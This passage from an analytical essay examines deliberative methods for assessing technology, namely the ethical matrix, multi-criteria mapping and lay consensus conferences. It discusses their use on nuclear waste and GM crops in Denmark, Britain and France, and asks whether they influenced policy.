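The manual also prints anonymous complaints from participants. One asked, "how do we get to a decision point?" Others worried that talkative people could override the rest, that the mix of participants would determine which points got the most attention, and that too little time or expertise would lead to poorly considered conclusions. The complaint that the grid gives equal time to unequal issues is also partly about weighting. Spending half an hour on each cell in effect weights the cells equally, and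 splitting the farmers' row into four would give farmers four times as much discussion as well as four times as many points.

### Radioactive waste and the need for a recommendation

A committee on farm technology can end by listing its disagreements, but a government with nuclear waste eventually has to decide where to put it. Britain began a new programme for this in 2001, after earlier attempts to find a site had failed. Cotton (2009), in *Evaluating the 'Ethical Matrix' as a Radioactive Waste Management Deliberative Decision-Support Tool*, asked whether the matrix could help the communities that might live beside the waste.

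His trial grid has five rows: government institutions, the nuclear industry, the host community, future generations and the environment. In the justice column, the host community should receive compensation, but nobody should use money to tempt a poor community into volunteering. These two demands conflict within one cell, so giving it a single score would hide the hardest question in the case.

Cotton finds four main problems:

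- The matrix includes no method for justifying the choice of principles.
- It has few rows and columns, so people may overlook a group that is missing.
- It shows how a technology affects each group separately, but not how the groups affect one another.
- It has no way of "closing down" a discussion, which means cutting through the disagreement to reach a clear recommendation.

On the last problem, Cotton quotes Whiting's remark that, depending on the weights, "almost any ethical evaluation can be supported". He also considers a proposal by Gamborg, who applied the matrix to forestry. Under this proposal, a spokesperson for each group would present its case, panel members and a lay audience would mark each principle as upheld, violated or unaffected, and the organisers would collate the answers into a verdict. Cotton objects that lay people would only be voting on a grid that others had designed,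 and that collating the votes puts the majority's values above the minority's.

He would rather let participants choose the principles and the rows. Kaiser's group had tried this with lay people in a workshop on GM fish, and compared it with a workshop where nine experts used a ready-made grid. The experts all said the matrix helped, but they complained of too little time, gaps in their knowledge and too narrow a range of participants. The lay group replaced autonomy with dignity and added a row for the research community. Some members also wanted a row for future generations, but the group agreed to cover them under consumers. That is a point in favour of Schroeder and Palmer's compulsory rows, because people filling in a row about consumers can easily think only of today's and forget those living in 2100.

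Cotton's alternative is a sequence of tools. Participants first question experts and receive information from the industry, the government and campaign groups. They then list everyone the decision affects and map the relationships between them. For choosing principles, *Ethical assessment in radioactive waste management* (Cotton, 2009) proposes reflective equilibrium, Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Organisers might use pictures or stories to draw out participants' first reactions, then ask them to test those reactions against a long list of principles. Finally, the group turns its considered judgements into policy options.

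Cotton's doctoral thesis, *Developing stakeholder and community decision support tools for the consideration of ethics* (2008), reports that lay participants quickly engaged with the technical and ethical issues and that the structured format helped them reflect on a broad range of ethical perspectives. This is encouraging about the quality of the discussion, but it does not show that people end up agreeing, and reflective equilibrium does not guarantee that they will. People in a village near the proposed site and people in a distant city could each reach a coherent set of judgements and still disagree about where the waste should go.

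### A method that does use weights

Cotton borrowed the phrase "closing down" from Andrew Stirling of the University of Sussex. In 1997 Stirling had devised multi-criteria mapping, a method that uses explicit numerical weights to compare policy options openly. He tested it in 1998–99 with Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch and funding from the food company Unilever. According to Beekman, they recruited twelve people from different groups with an interest in GM crops and interviewed each one alone for two to three hours.

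Each participant started with six strategies for British farming, some with GM crops and some without, and could add others. Participants then chose their own criteria for judging the strategies. They gave every strategy an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, to allow for scientific uncertainty and differences in circumstances, and weighted the criteria by importance. A spreadsheet multiplied the scores by the weights, added the results and displayed a ranking, which participants could revise until it matched their own judgement.

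Here is a simplified example with invented scores out of 100 and only two criteria:

| Strategy | Farm income | Wildlife | Total if wildlife counts for 60% | Total if income counts for 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GM crop | 60 to 80 | 20 to 70 | 36 to 74 | 44 to 76 |
| Organic crop | 30 to 50 | 60 to 80 | 48 to 68 | 42 to 62 |

If wildlife counts for more, the GM crop is ahead on the optimistic scores and behind on the pessimistic ones, so better evidence about wildlife could change the ranking. If income counts for more, the GM crop is ahead on both. A single score in each cell would have hidden this difference.

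Stirling and Mayer also showed participants how their rankings would change under different weights. Later, using a measure of diversity from ecology, they asked participants to consider how far to guard against ignorance and against differences in people's values. A mixture of strategies may do worse than the best single one if all goes as expected, but it leaves alternatives if something goes wrong. All the participants then met at a workshop to discuss and confirm the results.

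Adding up scores is easier to defend here than in the matrix. Each total represents one person's view, using weights that person chose, and anyone who finds the ranking absurd can correct it. Comparing several strategies also reduces the risk of overlooking a better option. But the method produces twelve rankings, and averaging them would bring back the question of how much each person's view should count. Someone still has to choose, although they can see whether the participants disagree about the evidence or about what matters.

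The method also assumes that every concern can be traded off against others. Someone who believes that no increase in yield can justify injuring an animal can only approximate that belief with a very large weight, and a large enough gain in yield could still outweigh a small injury. Stirling and Mayer reported that their participants cared about animal welfare and good environmental management but did not treat either as absolute. They had only twelve participants, so this is weak evidence about how many people hold absolute objections. A group that includes people with such objections would need a way to rule options out before scoring.

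## The consensus conference: how a lay panel questions experts

In a consensus conference, a lay panel of citizens with no professional expertise in the subject must weigh the issues themselves, without a grid or scores. They argue until they agree on the text of a report.

The Danish parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, and the board ran the first conference of this kind in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, count 18 in Denmark by the end of 1999 and at least 19 elsewhere, ten of them on genetically modified organisms in food and farming. Britain held its first in 1994, on plant biotechnology. It is a good example because one of the panel members, a bank operations manager called Geoffrey Lee, wrote an account of it.

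### Choosing the topic and the panel

According to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, the Danish Board received well over 100 project suggestions a year in the early 2000s. Its governors cut these to 20, its staff wrote a two-page report on each, and the governors picked six or seven. They looked for technologies that affected many people and usually caused conflict. One or two projects a year became consensus conferences. For each conference, a management committee defines the exact subject, oversees recruitment and chooses the speakers who brief the panel.

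Britain had no such board. Staff at London's Science Museum proposed the 1994 conference, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public research funder, paid for it. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) reports that the council was reluctant until it heard that the subject would be crops, "the least contentious" area of biotechnology. This was nearly the opposite of the Danish reason for choosing a topic.

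The organisers advertised in regional newspapers, and more than 400 people applied. According to the Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, a steering committee selected 16 of them as a cross-section by age, gender, education, home region and interest. But Watts (1994), in *Getting a taste of things to come*, reported that the choice was random. The panel had eight men and eight women aged 18 to 65, including a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer.

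Danish panels are about the same size, with 12 to 16 members, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026). A group that small can't be a statistical sample of a country, and people who answer an advertisement are probably more curious than average. Some British panel members tried to discuss plant biotechnology with people at home and found that hardly anyone was interested.

Marris and Joly report that the Danish Board allows about 12 months to organise a conference, while the Context Institute says six. The Board's annual subsidy was about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million), and a third of it went to technology assessment. Split evenly among six or seven projects, that third would be $80,000 to $95,000 each, though a conference probably costs more than the average project.

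### Two weekends of preparation

The panel first met in Oxford in September 1994. According to *Real-World Examples*, which summarises Lee's account, a scientist, an industrialist, a regulator and an environmentalist gave their different views of the technology. Lee found the weekend overwhelming but noticed he was starting to make sense of the issues. Some members worried that their facilitator was joining in the argument instead of just running the meeting.

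At the second weekend, in October, the panel heard more experts, some of whom it had helped to choose. Lee was amazed to see opposing experts come "very close to blows" under questioning. The members also drafted their own questions, including why anyone needed the technology, what it would do to developing countries, who could own a plant gene, and whether armies might use genetic engineering. From these they produced seven key questions for the public hearing, including how plant biotechnology would affect consumers, what moral problems it raised, and whether regulators could control it effectively.

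A lay panel has an advantage over the ethical matrix because it can ask why anyone needs a product. That question has no cell of its own in Mepham's bST grid.

Some members changed their minds during the preparation. Deanna Brostoff, who ran a catering business, told Watts that she would once have opposed plant biotechnology because she was "always against tampering", but could now see the benefits. Supporters of the method expect such changes. According to the Open University's *The consensus conference concept*, they presume that members learn facts and may change their opinions but keep their basic values, and so can still speak for the public. This presumption is hard to check, because an opinion about "tampering" may well be a value.

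If preparation can change opinions, it matters who does the preparing. Another panel member, customs officer Dave Chamberlain, said in October that the group had not yet met anyone fiercely opposed to plant biotechnology. The organisers had offered a list of 26 experts for the hearing, and the panel soon asked for more names. Levidow reports that two members of the steering committee had tried and failed to keep "extreme" anti-biotechnology groups off the list. Just before the hearing, a museum employee said in Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994) that it had been difficult to find enough experts to match the panel's demands. Lee thought the panel had spent too long planning the stage layout and too little time choosing witnesses.

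### The hearing and the night of drafting

The public conference ran from 2 to 4 November at Regent's College in London. Danish conferences usually last four days, as did the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995), held in a Copenhagen theatre. The London witnesses included John Beringer, who chaired the government's advisory committee on releases of GM organisms; Ed Dart of Zeneca Seeds; and Sue Mayer of Greenpeace, who later helped test multi-criteria mapping.

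Every panel member asked questions or made comments. Environmentalists in the audience doubted that the panel understood the science well enough to recommend policies. Lee thought this objection missed the point, because the panel's task was to say how the public would want the research to proceed and, if necessary, be controlled. Lee's reply reasonably answers the doubt about technical competence, but it assumes that 16 volunteers can speak for the public.

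A Danish panel has about 24 hours to write its report. The British panel started writing at 5 p.m. on the second day and had to get its report to the printers by midnight. It shut everyone else out, including the facilitator. Marris and Joly explain that the panel wanted to demonstrate its independence because campaigners had accused the organisers of belonging to the biotechnology lobby.

The members elected Lee as chair and made a folder for each of the seven questions. Everyone put written thoughts into the folders, and groups of two or three used them to draft answers. The whole panel was then supposed to check the drafts. Removing every disagreement took far longer than they expected, so after dinner they gave up on the small groups and went through the questions together. Members grew irritable, and the report went to the printers at 5.30 in the morning. The panel presented it at ten,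 experts commented, the audience asked questions, and the conference ended at noon. The organisers then sent the report to politicians, scientists, companies and journalists. In Denmark, panels' reports go to parliament as well as to the press.

Lee's main complaint was the lack of time, and he recommended at least one more preparatory weekend.

### What the British panel concluded

The panel accepted plant biotechnology on conditions. It saw possible benefits, but warned that genes might spread to related crops, that pests might become resistant, and that laboratory experiments could not predict long-term effects. It considered British regulation among the strictest anywhere, with room for improvement. It also criticised researchers and producers for trying to create a market for their products when nobody had expressed a need for them. Its demands included:

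- mandatory labels on food containing GM organisms
- an independent ombudsman to monitor how the technology was controlled
- no extension of patent rights, because "the goalposts are being moved to the advantage of multinational companies"
- research designed to help poorer countries, and a share of the profits for countries whose plants supplied the genes
- a regular place for consensus conferences in parliamentary decisions

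The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". The campaign group Genetics Forum printed extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with government policy. Both readings are fair, since the panel supported the technology only under conditions that the government had not met.

### How the method differs from its relatives

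The name "consensus conference" comes from medicine. Wallace (2001), in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, traces it to 1976, when the US Congress became alarmed at rising health costs. The National Institutes of Health responded with "consensus development conferences" to assess whether new medical technologies were safe and effective. European countries had held more than 100 medical conferences of this kind by 1995. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes the American model as expert-based, whereas the Danes gave the main role to lay people.

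| Method | Who takes part | What they do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish consensus conference | 10 to 16 citizens | Prepare, question experts in public, deliberate | One joint report |
| Medical consensus conference | Mainly specialists | Assess the evidence on a treatment | Advice on its use |
| Delphi method | Experts, anonymously | Answer questionnaires, read the replies, revise | Expert judgements, often closer together |
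| Opinion poll | Often 1,000 people or more | Answer once, without preparation | Percentages |
| Citizens' assembly | Often 50 to 150 citizens, mostly chosen by lot | Hear evidence and deliberate over several weekends | Recommendations, often by vote |

Lay panels also write differently from experts. Lars Klüver of the Danish Board told Times Higher Education that the panels' conclusions are "very political" and that members openly state what they think is right and wrong. One expert complained to the Board that a panel had drawn conclusions on matters nobody had asked him about.

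In *Taking tomatoes seriously*, Durant (1994), then assistant director of the Science Museum, explained why the museum did not just commission a poll. He doubted that instant answers on a street corner were useful on technically complex subjects. Britain's first "deliberative" poll, held earlier that year, measured how opinions changed as people learned more. For it, 300 people spent a weekend in a Manchester television studio discussing crime with experts and politicians. A consensus conference provides almost no information about how many people hold a view. A deliberative poll of that size gives a much better idea, but its participants do not have to write anything together, whereas a consensus conference provides reasons and conditions in the citizens' own words.

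### Does the pressure to agree hide dissent?

In the British case, the panel's report probably hid some disagreement. Levidow says the organisers told the panel to write a single report with no minority views. In private, members had raised concerns about who controlled biotechnology, including who set research priorities and who was accountable. He argues that the report largely reduced these concerns to safety controls and patents. He slightly overstates this, because the ombudsman and the panel's call to monitor multinational companies are also about control. But readers of the report can't tell whether all 16 members were satisfied with these measures or some wanted much more.

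Exhaustion makes this worse. Lee wrote that a conflict of opinion at two in the morning tests how deeply people hold their convictions, but people could equally give way because they are tired. The Open University makes a related criticism, that a panel is unlikely to agree on anything radical, so its report tends to be bland.

The Danish rules are less strict than the British ones. The Board's guidelines tell panels to seek the widest possible agreement but allow minority opinions when members differ very widely. The French panel of 1998 had almost identical instructions, and it wrote that "part of the panel" favoured a moratorium on GM crops until its conditions were met. Organisers can therefore avoid much of the problem by letting panels record disagreement.

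Some critics object to seeking consensus at all. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, quote Felt and Wynne, who ask why consensus should help policymakers more than a description of where people still disagree. Horst and Irwin also discuss the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards conflict as unavoidable in a democracy and distrusts attempts to remove it through discussion. These are good reasons to publish the disagreements, but not to stop looking for agreement. A regulator who will approve a crop anyway would learn something useful from a list of conditions that 16 very different people could all accept.

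Horst and Irwin also link the history of the Danish ideal of consensus to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who promoted "folk high schools" where ordinary Danes would learn through dialogue. The word for his ideal, *folkelig*, means something like "popular" or "of the people". In this tradition, lay people understand the common good better than experts, whose view is limited to their own field. Horst and Irwin warn other countries against importing the conference as a ready-made tool without the political culture around it.

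The British and French cases give this warning some support. Critics of the London conference, cited by Levidow, thought that having one group ask and the other answer encouraged the panel to defer to experts. In France, organisers and opponents alike felt that the word "consensus" implied manipulation, so the organisers called their event a citizens' conference. But Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, in *Publics at the technology table*, compared conferences on food biotechnology held in Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999 and concluded that the model "travels well". Panels outside Denmark could also be assertive. The British panel threw out its facilitator, and the French panel interrupted its teachers so often that a newspaper called the citizens discourteous. The procedure seems to work in other countries, though the belief that lay people have a special claim to be heard may be harder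 to establish there.

### Who sets the question?

Involve's *Consensus Conference*, a guide to the method, says that the citizens define the key points of the debate. But other people choose the subject and invite the speakers who brief the citizens beforehand.

A German exercise of 1991–92 shows how much can depend on the choice of subject. Its 50 or so participants were mostly experts and representatives of organisations, so it was not a consensus conference. They assessed crops modified to survive weedkiller. Environmental groups wanted to compare these crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. The coordinator called the exercise "technology-induced" as opposed to "problem-induced", meaning that participants started with a product and assessed its consequences instead of starting with weeds and considering what to do about them. Critics therefore had to prove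 that the crops were dangerous, but supporters of the crops did not have to prove that anyone needed them. The environmental groups left before the end.

The French conference of June 1998 had a similar starting point. In November 1997, the government announced a public debate on GM crops and, in the same press release, said it would authorise farmers to grow a GM maize. It handed the conference to a parliamentary technology office under Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a member of parliament who was already conducting an inquiry into the subject. The request for that inquiry had covered the uses of genetic knowledge in general, but the office narrowed it to food and farming.

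Le Déaut influenced much more than the topic. Four of his scientific advisers and three social scientists formed the steering committee, which had no seats for companies or campaign groups. The committee used his private interviews with experts to decide which themes speakers should cover at the preparatory weekends. The panel was to choose its witnesses from the people he had interviewed. A marketing agency recruited the citizens because the committee feared that pressure groups would plant members if it advertised in a newspaper. The process took six months.

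After questioning 27 experts and drafting for 20 hours, the panel gave an answer that many observers called a "yes, but". It asked for reliable labels, legal liability for future harm, more public research on ecological risks, representatives of society in the regulatory system, and an end to antibiotic-resistance genes in GM plants. Marris and Joly think the set-up left little or no room to question technological progress itself.

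A month earlier, the Swiss Center for Technology Assessment had held a "PubliForum" on electricity and society. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* (2001) compares the two conferences and counts the Swiss one as a success and the French one as a failure. It concludes that how democratic a consensus conference is depends heavily on how the issue is first framed.

The comparison is suggestive, but the conferences differed in more than framing. "Electricity and society" names a broad area of life, which leaves a panel free to consider other sources of power or using less of it, while "GM organisms in agriculture and food" names a product. But according to Marris and Joly, the Swiss chose electricity largely because they thought GM organisms were too sensitive for a first attempt. Switzerland also held a referendum on genetic technology around the same time. A calmer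 subject may have made the Swiss conference easier to run well, whatever its framing.

Problems with framing also occur outside biotechnology. Britain's second conference, in 1999, dealt with radioactive waste. *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* describes how the conference's framing excluded some key questions from the debate.

A determined panel can challenge its brief, as the British one did in 1994 when it asked why anyone needed plant biotechnology. But it needs witnesses who know about the alternatives to plant biotechnology if it is to judge whether one of them would work better. An organiser who wants a real answer could start from the problem, such as how farmers should control weeds, and invite people who work on different solutions.

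## Did consensus conferences change policy?

A consensus conference is only advisory. Even in Denmark, where people expect Parliament and the political parties to respond explicitly to a panel's report, no law requires them to. The conferences therefore affected policy only if politicians and officials used the reports.

"Influence" can mean several things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

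| Level | What happened | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Decision-makers knew about the panel's report | Surveys of politicians, mentions in parliament |
| Debate | The conference changed what people discussed, or who took part | Press coverage, new groups taking a position |
| Reasons | Decision-makers used the panel's conclusions to justify a choice | Speeches, official papers, interviews |
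| Outcome | The decision would have been different without the conference | A plan that officials changed after the report, with no better explanation for the change |

Awareness and debate may matter in the long run, but a conference influences a decision only if it affects the reasons or the outcome.

It is very hard to show that a conference changed a decision, because nobody can observe what would have been decided without it. Politicians also listen to their parties, newspapers, lobbyists and voters. A panel of ordinary citizens will often want what most voters want, so a government that follows public opinion may do what the panel asked even if no minister has read its report. Timing makes the conference's effect even harder to separate from other influences, because Marris and Joly found that governments took up conferences on GM food mostly once a public controversy was under way,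 when there was already pressure to change policy.

A hospital dispute in the English city of Leicester illustrates what good evidence would look like. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) describes how the local health authority announced in 1999 that Glenfield hospital would concentrate on planned care and lose its new heart unit. A petition against the plan gathered 150,000 signatures. In March 2000 a citizens' jury, a close relative of the consensus conference, heard witnesses and deliberated for four days. It agreed that one hospital should specialise in planned care, but chose a different one. The petition might have defeated the original plan anyway, but the authority accepted the jury's choice of hospital, and a health administrator involved in the decision later called the jury the biggest single factor in ending the impasse.

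At the other extreme, Goodin and Dryzek describe a citizens' jury in New South Wales on deposits for drink containers. Before the jury met, the beverage industry reportedly got the state's premier to promise not to legislate, whatever the jury recommended.

### Denmark in 1987

The first Danish consensus conference, on gene technology, has the strongest claim to have changed policy. Afterwards, Parliament voted to exclude animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987–1990. Levidow (2009), in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?*, says this vote accepted one of the panel's key recommendations. Goodin and Dryzek quote an earlier account that credits the Danish conferences of the late 1980s with the same decision and two others: limits on genetic screening by employers and insurers, and a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. They add that nobody can prove a conference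 was decisive, and that a sceptic could say the government might have chosen these policies anyway.

The timing supports the claim. The Danish Board of Technology scheduled the conference to coincide with a parliamentary debate on gene technology, so members of parliament heard from the panel while they had a decision to make.

But Parliament was already cautious about gene technology. Environmental groups had started a public debate in the mid-1980s, and NOAH, the Danish branch of Friends of the Earth, had published booklets calling for new laws. In 1986 a "green" majority in Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act, which prohibited releases of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences. In practice this stopped releases for several years. Parliament also paid for an information campaign and reserved some of the money for NOAH and the trade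 unions. NOAH organised ten public conferences of its own, on subjects including animal welfare and ethics. An MP who opposed research on modified animals could have formed that view from any of these sources.

The 1986 Act explains the general caution better than it explains the vote on animals, because the Act dealt with releases into the environment and the vote was about which research the state should fund. The vote matched the panel's recommendation, so it is fairly likely that the panel supplied a reason for the decision, or at least made it easier to defend. Showing that the panel changed the outcome would require evidence such as a draft of the programme that included animals, or statements from MPs that they would otherwise have voted to fund the research. Levidow cites neither, and nor do Goodin and Dryzek.

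Levidow thinks the conference had a larger effect later, through public debate. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, often with speakers from environmental groups. The trade unions ran a programme on questions such as whether modified crops would relieve or worsen the problems of growing a single crop over large areas. Parliament's Environment Committee then questioned regulators about how GM crops would affect weedkiller use and farming as a whole, often using questions that campaign groups had supplied. Danish officials later proposed that the EU assess these effects too, while the dominant member states ignored them or assumed they were harmless.

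The conference could plausibly have influenced policy this way, but it was only one step, and NOAH could have given the committee its questions without a lay panel. Borch and Rasmussen (2003), in *Debating the future of genetically modified plants*, wrote that the Danish debate over modified crops was deadlocked 16 years after the conference. They had trouble finding anyone from a campaign group to join their workshop because the groups suspected the project favoured the technology.

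### Asking the members of parliament

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) looked for political influence by combining a postal survey of Danish MPs with in-depth interviews. He also reported a representative opinion poll on whether the public was aware of the conferences.

The survey and the poll measure awareness well, and interviews can also bring out the reasons behind a vote. All these methods are much weaker evidence about outcomes, because few people can say reliably how they would have voted if they hadn't seen a particular report, and politicians have an obvious motive to claim they listened to citizens.

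Joss concluded that public participation should help elected institutions assess technology and should not replace their judgement. He also thought participation was more likely to be effective where it was connected to strong and articulate associations and campaign groups outside government.

That fits what happened in 1987, when NOAH, the trade unions and the adult education movement all kept the subject under discussion. It also makes the conferences' influence harder to measure, because if they work best alongside active campaign groups, policy will tend to change in cases where campaigners might have changed it without a conference.

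### Britain in 1994

The British conference on plant biotechnology was much less likely to affect a decision. Parliament had no relevant decision to make at the time, and there was little public debate. According to Levidow, civil servants criticised the choice of topic for this reason.

Officials at the Environment Ministry still saw the panel's report, which had called their rules strict, as helpful for defending those rules. The biotechnology industry and several ministries were pressing for looser regulation. The report probably influenced the reasons officials could give for keeping the rules, but they already wanted to keep them before the panel met. Levidow does not identify any decision that changed as a result.

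### France in 1998

The French government launched its citizens' conference itself, but never said how it would use the result and never explicitly answered the panel. Le Déaut, the member of parliament who ran the conference, submitted his own report on GM crops eight days after the panel presented its conclusions. He had been consulting experts for months, and some observers doubted that the citizens could have affected his opinion so quickly. He supported most of their recommendations and explained where he disagreed.

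On 30 July 1998 the government announced its policy. Marris and Joly followed what happened over the next year or so, and their account allows a comparison with what the government had said in November 1997, before it had recruited a panel:

| Request from the panel | Government position in November 1997 | After the conference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable labels, and tracing of GM products through the food chain | Promised precise labels | Promised a national tracing system as well, but had not set it up by 1999 |
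| Representatives of society in the regulatory system | Promised to make the expert committee more open to consumer and environmental groups | Still discussing a major reform in 1999 |
| More public research on ecological risks | Promised a committee to monitor the effects of GM maize | Provided substantial new money for research |
| A moratorium until the panel's conditions were met (part of the panel only) | No new approvals, except for maize, until the debate was over | A two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape that can cross with other species, and approval of two more kinds of GM maize |

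The government turned down the panel's request about antibiotic-resistance genes. It considered the risk minor and decided to judge plants with such genes case by case.

The government at least partly met a fairly high share of the panel's requests, but most of these matches cannot be due to the panel, because the policy of July 1998 was essentially the policy of November 1997. Any study that measures influence by the share of recommendations a government adopts has this problem. Researchers need to find out what the government intended beforehand, and they should give more credit for a change of course than for a promise the government had already made.

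Senior civil servants told Marris and Joly that the panel had supported the government's position. Marris and Joly broadly agree, and think the conference gave legitimacy to initiatives that some people in the government had not accepted. In June 1999 France went further and called for the EU to suspend new approvals of modified crops. This was consistent with the panel's concerns, but Marris and Joly do not claim that the panel caused it.

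The case for an effect on debate is stronger. While the conference was being prepared, French policy was largely on hold and both sides thought that almost anything could happen. New campaign groups appeared, existing ones formed coalitions, and food retailers had to take a position. The national agricultural research institute published its first dossier on genetically modified organisms. Some of this activity would probably have happened without a conference, because the November announcement also authorised farmers to grow GM maize.

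### Denmark in 1999

Denmark held another conference on GM food in March 1999. The 14 panel members did not want a complete ban. According to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), they asked for very strict rules, full information for consumers, measures against monopolies, and access to modified plants for developing countries. They also wanted more public research, so that the authorities would know as much about the products as the manufacturers did.

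The Participedia entry lists "evidence of impact", but only on people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. It has no information on whether the recommendations entered policy. Levidow thinks public demands of this kind, including the panel's worries about monopolies and ethics, ended up as stricter controls on physical risks.

Later in 1999, Denmark joined France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in blocking new EU approvals. The conference may not have caused this, even though the block began so soon after it. The list of conferences that Marris and Joly reproduce has none in Greece, Italy or Luxembourg, which took the same position, and Britain had held a conference on plant biotechnology but was not in the group. With so few countries this is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments did not need a lay panel to oppose GM crops and were not bound to oppose them after holding one.

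Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States and attributed their different roles to each country's political system. Denmark actively includes outside groups in making policy, and it integrated its conferences into that process. The French state, which is less open to such groups, used its conference to manage a problem. In the United States, where groups are free to lobby but the state does little to include them, the conference served as advocacy. If this is right, the same procedure could produce equally thoughtful reports in all three countries but affect policy very differently.

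### Effects on companies

Some of the more specific claims of influence are about companies. In November 1992 a Danish panel discussed "technological animals", meaning animals altered by technology for human purposes. The panel condemned designing animals to withstand the harsh conditions of existing farms, but supported genetic engineering that could help treat incurable diseases. According to an account quoted by Goodin and Dryzek, Novo Nordisk, a large Danish biotechnology company, then re-evaluated its research strategy and wanted to focus on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce medicines.

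If that account is correct, a company changed its development plans, which is more than most governments did. But Novo Nordisk already sold insulin, so the panel's advice suited its business. A company that made its money from farm animals would have been a harder test. Klüver (1998) claimed in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* that lay people do as good a job as an ethicist and bring "large political credibility" that no single academic could have. Klyüver worked for the Danish Board, so this is an advocate's view, but such credibility could plausibly lead a company to care what 15 or so citizens think.

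Monsanto sent a representative to Australia's 1999 conference on GM food. He treated the citizens as if they needed instruction and reassurance, and they reacted with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat on the floor and listened to their report from the balcony. Goodin and Dryzek say that Monsanto realised for the first time that it could lose the public relations battle, and changed its communications strategy, but they don't report any change to its products. The conference also attracted a lot of press coverage, and politicians cited it in later debates on legislation.

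### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003 Britain consulted the public on a much larger scale, through a debate about GM crops. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow a weedkiller-tolerant GM maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Conservation agencies had warned that changes in weedkiller use could harm farm wildlife, so the government paid for large field trials. Its advisory commission on biotechnology also recommended the public debate, to cover the wider questions.

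The result was "GM Nation?", a series of about 675 meetings held that summer that anyone could attend. More than 20,000 people took part. Unlike a consensus conference, it had no panel that had to agree on a report, because the organisers wanted to find out what people thought. Separately, a panel of experts reviewed the science and a government department examined the costs and benefits. The government promised to take public opinion into account "as far as possible".

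People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops are not typical of the population, and an industry coalition complained that activists had hijacked the debate. The organisers had prepared for this problem by setting up ten closed groups and screening candidates to keep activists out. The groups met for a day, spent two weeks exploring the subject, and met for another day. Levidow objects that the screening treated the least informed citizens as the most representative.

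The official report found that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, mistrusted the government and multinational companies, and wanted more research. Few people supported growing the crops commercially soon. Attitudes hardened as people engaged with the subject, which suggests that information may not reassure the public. According to Goodin and Dryzek, clear messages emerged from both the closed groups and the open meetings, so self-selection probably does not explain the overall caution.

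The official evaluators found it hard to distinguish activists from the uninvolved public, since many participants' views on GM crops were part of a wider outlook on the world. They also criticised the briefing material for the closed groups. It contained opposing views, but the organisers had removed the sources' names, and people often judge a claim partly by who is making it. Another assessment, quoted by Goodin and Dryzek, found widespread cynicism about whether the debate would affect policy, and blamed this partly on the government's statements and actions around the same time.

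When the report came out, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, promised to "reflect carefully" on it, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*. In February 2004 she told the House of Commons that people were aware of the technology's potential benefits but still had concerns, which the government had to address (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2004). On 9 March she announced that the government agreed "in principle" to commercial growing of the GM maize, subject to two conditions. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reported that campaigners felt the government had ignored the debate.

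In its written reply, the government said it would keep assessing each crop separately and that existing rules could deal with most of the public's concerns. It did promise further action on labels, choice for farmers and consumers, and separating modified crops from others.

Goodin and Dryzek count this as a partial success. They argue that the government wanted to move policy in favour of GM crops and failed, and they list "GM Nation?" among the exercises that slowed a policy down. The field trials better explain much of what happened. In the February debate, a Conservative MP pointed out that only one of the three crops in the trials had passed. That crop was maize, which the government agreed to in March. Participants in "GM Nation?" had been wary of GM crops in general, so if ministers had followed them, they would probably have delayed the maize too. "GM Nation?" is more likely to have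 influenced the promises on labels and separation, because the government presented those as a response to public concerns.

### How common was influence across Europe?

The broader evidence is mostly discouraging. Danielle Bütschi and Michael Nentwich's 2002 survey of European exercises, cited by Levidow, found that public participation in assessing technology rarely had a demonstrable effect on political decisions. A later EU-funded comparison, described in CORDIS's *Participatory technology assessment*, found that the public generally had little involvement and that experts and civil servants did most of the assessing.

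The exercises may still have had effects that nobody managed to trace. After reviewing cases in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain, Levidow concludes that participation helped to hold governments accountable for how they regulated GM crops, such as which environmental effects they considered, but did not make them justify their decision to promote the crops in the first place. Even the changes in regulation depended on campaigners who kept pressing governments after a panel had ended.

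Someone looking for subtle effects can easily see them where there are none. Levidow's argument is most convincing for Denmark, where he can point to regulators who had to answer new questions from a parliamentary committee. It is weaker for France, where the government was already moving in the direction the panel recommended.

Levidow recommends holding such exercises during key periods of government decision-making. The Danish Board did this in 1987. The British conference of 1994 came when there was nothing to decide, and the French one came after the government had authorised the most disputed crop. Timing could plausibly explain some of the differences, although the Danish conference also had a sympathetic Parliament.

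The Danish Board of Technology, a public body, had organised more than 20 consensus conferences by 2011, when the government dissolved it, according to Participedia. Its successor, the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, is private and still uses the method. The closure is weak evidence of whether the conferences worked, because a government might close such a board to save money or because it finds the advice inconvenient. But Parliament is probably less obliged to answer a private foundation than a board it set up itself.

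## Did ethical matrices and legal ethics tests change approvals?

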